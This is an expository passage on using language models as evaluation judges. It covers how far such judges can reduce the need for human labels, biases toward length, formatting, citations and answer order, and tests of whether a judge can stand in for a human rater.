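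For tests that score each output separately, the judge has to predict the difference between two systems' human scores on the same item. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A metric with a correlation of −0.6 saves as many labels as one with +0.6, since the correction can give it a negative weight. When they tested the method on six datasets from the WMT translation contests, paired comparisons were generally more efficient.

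A high agreement rate between a judge and humans doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts a random 90% of its answers. The judge's verdict is right for 82% of the answers, and its acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with whether the answers are correct, so they save no human labels.

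### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove their limit for estimates of a single model's accuracy. They assume that each answer is right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is at most as informative as two human labels alone, no matter how many items the judge scores.

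An example shows why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes 100 errors in checking its answers. The most useful judge of this accuracy would catch all 100 wrong answers but also reject 100 right ones. Its acceptances would then be completely reliable, but only half of its 200 rejections would be correct. Before using the judge, the tester faces a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ per answer. Afterwards, all the uncertainty is in the 20% of answers that the judge rejected, each of which is equally likely to be right or wrong:

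$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05, \qquad \rho^2 = 1 - \frac{0.05}{0.09} \approx 0.44$$

The judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%. For a model with accuracy $b$ and a judge with the same error rate as the model, the largest possible reduction is $1 - 1/(2b)$, which approaches one half as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The reduction is smaller if the judge's errors are distributed less favorably.

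The theorem rarely applies to win rates between similar models. A model that wins half its comparisons has a score of 50%, and almost any judge agrees with people more often than that, so the condition on the judge's accuracy fails. The limit in the table above then applies, and saving more than half the labels requires agreement above 85%. Dorner and colleagues measured such comparisons on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging six models. For every model, each human label combined with GPT-4's judgments was worth less than two human labels alone.

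The MMLU experiments used leading models from 2024 as judges, which graded other models against their own answers instead of the answer key. Using a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the model under test was Llama 2 7B, which is much weaker than the judges. Those judges are now far behind the best models, so the measured reductions don't describe current judges. The theorem still applies to current judges because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test.

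### Ways around the limit

A judge that makes fewer errors than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. If it makes $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the model, each human label can replace at most $2/\varepsilon$ labels used without the judge. A tenfold saving therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many errors as the model. A developer testing a small, cheap model may have such a judge, but a tester comparing the strongest models usually doesn't.

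Another option is to make judging easier than doing the task. With a reference answer to a mathematics problem, even a weak judge can often recognise a correct solution it couldn't have found. A judge can also use tools to run a program or recalculate a total. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks like these. With such aids, the theorem's assumption that judging and answering are similarly hard no longer holds. They help less in comparing two sound reports, which may differ in emphasis or clarity rather than in facts a tool can check.

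The evidence that detailed criteria help is mixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested prompts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. A five-part rubric alone changed agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points. A longer prompt combined the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and showed each pair in both orders. It raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed it for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest agreement was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

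The judge can also report how confident it is instead of only choosing an answer. Dorner and colleagues tested this using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer. This raised the value of each human label, but when the judge assessed Claude 3.5, a stronger model, each label was still worth no more than two labels used without the judge.

Several judges together can predict human verdicts better than one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined 38 judges and used human labels to learn how much to trust their votes. Together, the 38 judges predicted the right verdicts better than a panel made up of the most accurate judge from each of nine model families.

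Testers can also choose more carefully which items people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the automatic scores to organise the human sample, then adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. Grouping items doesn't necessarily lift the twofold limit. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and had stronger models judge GPT-4, a human label combined with the judge's scores was worth more than two human labels alone in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with another.

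The usual formula also assumes the sampling plan is fixed in advance, but Arena and the 2026 translation contest collect more comparisons between systems that look close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from such data.

### Quality and presentation look the same in comparisons

Some testers try to correct a judge without any human labels. If the judge seems to favour long answers, they add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model and subtract its effect from the ratings. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't support this correction. In their model, the chance that the judge picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends on

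$$(\theta_a + c\,x_a) - (\theta_b + c\,x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the judge's bonus for elaboration. If the quality of every elaborate answer were 1 unit higher and the bonus 1 unit lower, all the predicted results would stay the same. The data can therefore fit a biased judge and an unbiased one equally well, however many comparisons the tester collects.

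Statistical software still produces an answer because it assumes something, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 judges on sets of 30 answers made of true and false statements, some with empty elaboration added. The correction helped five cheaper judges find the best five answers. For example, it raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%. But the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality, so the assumption was true by design. On two other benchmarks, where better answers also tended to be longer, the correction made the ranking worse.

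It did not help the most capable judges, which showed little bias towards elaboration. Warnings about verbosity based on older or cheaper judges may therefore no longer apply to the strongest ones.

Testers can separate the effect of presentation from that of content by showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Any difference in its verdicts must then come from the presentation. Testers can also check a correction against a few answers whose quality they know. With at least ten such answers, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions.

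Arena has more data for adjusting for length and style, because one model's answers vary in both. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones, so adjusting for length can still remove real differences in quality. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average towards the human average without identifying why they differ, but the corrected average also includes any bias that the human raters share.

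### Instructions against bias can hide real differences

A simpler remedy is to tell the judge to ignore presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges' preference for answers that display sources and citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 picked the one with citation-style formatting 85.8% of the time, so bias towards presentation isn't confined to old or cheap judges.

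The researchers then wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. The weaker answer had the citations. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time. Under the strictest instructions against bias, it picked the complete answer 2% of the time and called almost everything else a tie.

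That prompt was a stress test, but a milder one that told judges to put correctness first also made them less able to tell better answers from worse ones. With the milder prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer in 71.5% of cases and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The same judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a tester who checked only for bias and obvious errors would have missed the problem.

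Judging in two steps restored accuracy. The judge first turned each answer into a neutral record of its conclusion, evidence and gaps, then compared the records. The three commercial judges picked the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost. The first step may do part of the judging, because it lists missing evidence.

### Style, order and close comparisons

Soumik compared several biases in five judges. In one test, the two answers had the same content, but one used headings and lists and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges saw two identical answers, their preference for either position never exceeded 0.04.

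Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five automated judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges' preference may therefore not just reflect formatted text being clearer to readers. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the figures may not hold for current judges because all five date from 2025 or earlier.

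Order can still matter despite the small position bias. A judge can call identical answers a tie and still change its verdict on two similar answers when they swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 650 questions. Each question had six answers, which came from six models of very different strength in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of cases.

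People also struggled with these pairs. Twenty researchers needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy version and 10.4 on the hard one, and human verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent about a third of the time. As models converge, both the judge and the people checking it become less reliable. Having the judge write its own rubric before comparing the answers reduced its inconsistency by 16%.

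A common precaution is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts conflict. On LLMBar, a test where the worse answer is made to look appealing, this lowered the accuracy of all five of Soumik's judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of order separately for each judge. This works for order, unlike length, because the same pair can be shown in both orders. *DIAL* then uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared preferences towards people's.

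### Choosing a judge with few human labels

Testers usually choose a judge by checking which one agrees best with people on a small sample, but they can easily pick the wrong judge this way. Suppose one judge agrees with people on 70% of items and another on 66%, and the two give different verdicts on 20% of items. With 50 human labels, the worse judge comes out ahead about one time in four. Telling them apart reliably takes about 970 labels, according to the sample-size formula for paired comparisons. That may be more than the tester planned to collect for the whole evaluation.

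*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) improves on a random sample by choosing which items people label. The method draws 20 random subsets and measures how closely the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is most similar to that on the full set. Across 15 datasets, the method estimated the judge's reliability with 18.7% less error than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It works only if subsets that are typical in the judge's agreement with other models also tend to be typical in its agreement with people.

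A weak judge may not be worth using. *The RAT* (2026), a method for evaluating systems that look up documents before answering, used GPT-4o mini as a judge alongside 200 human labels. The judge accepted so many failures that its verdicts added little. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so this result doesn't show how much a current judge would add.

### When a model may replace a human rater

A judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other, so a fixed target such as 80% agreement is too high for some tasks and too low for others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with individual human raters. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance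 for the judge's lower cost. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt.

That test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if it very probably raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If human agreement is 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.45.

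Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of five prompts for each combination. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is little reason to trust the judge on another. About 100 items were often enough.

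A judge that passes such a test can still rank two similar models wrongly, because the test measures how much the judge disagrees with people overall, not whether its errors favour one of the models. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can be wrong about a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart. Guaranteeing the correct order of two models 2 points apart would take more than 99% agreement.

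Errors that affect all models equally distort a ranking much less than errors that favour some models. In a simulation on MMLU, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random kept the ranking almost intact. Llama 3 70B, used as a judge, was 79% accurate but scrambled the order of the ten best models. Testers therefore need human labels on the outputs of every model they want to rank, because a judge's bias towards one model doesn't predict its bias towards another.
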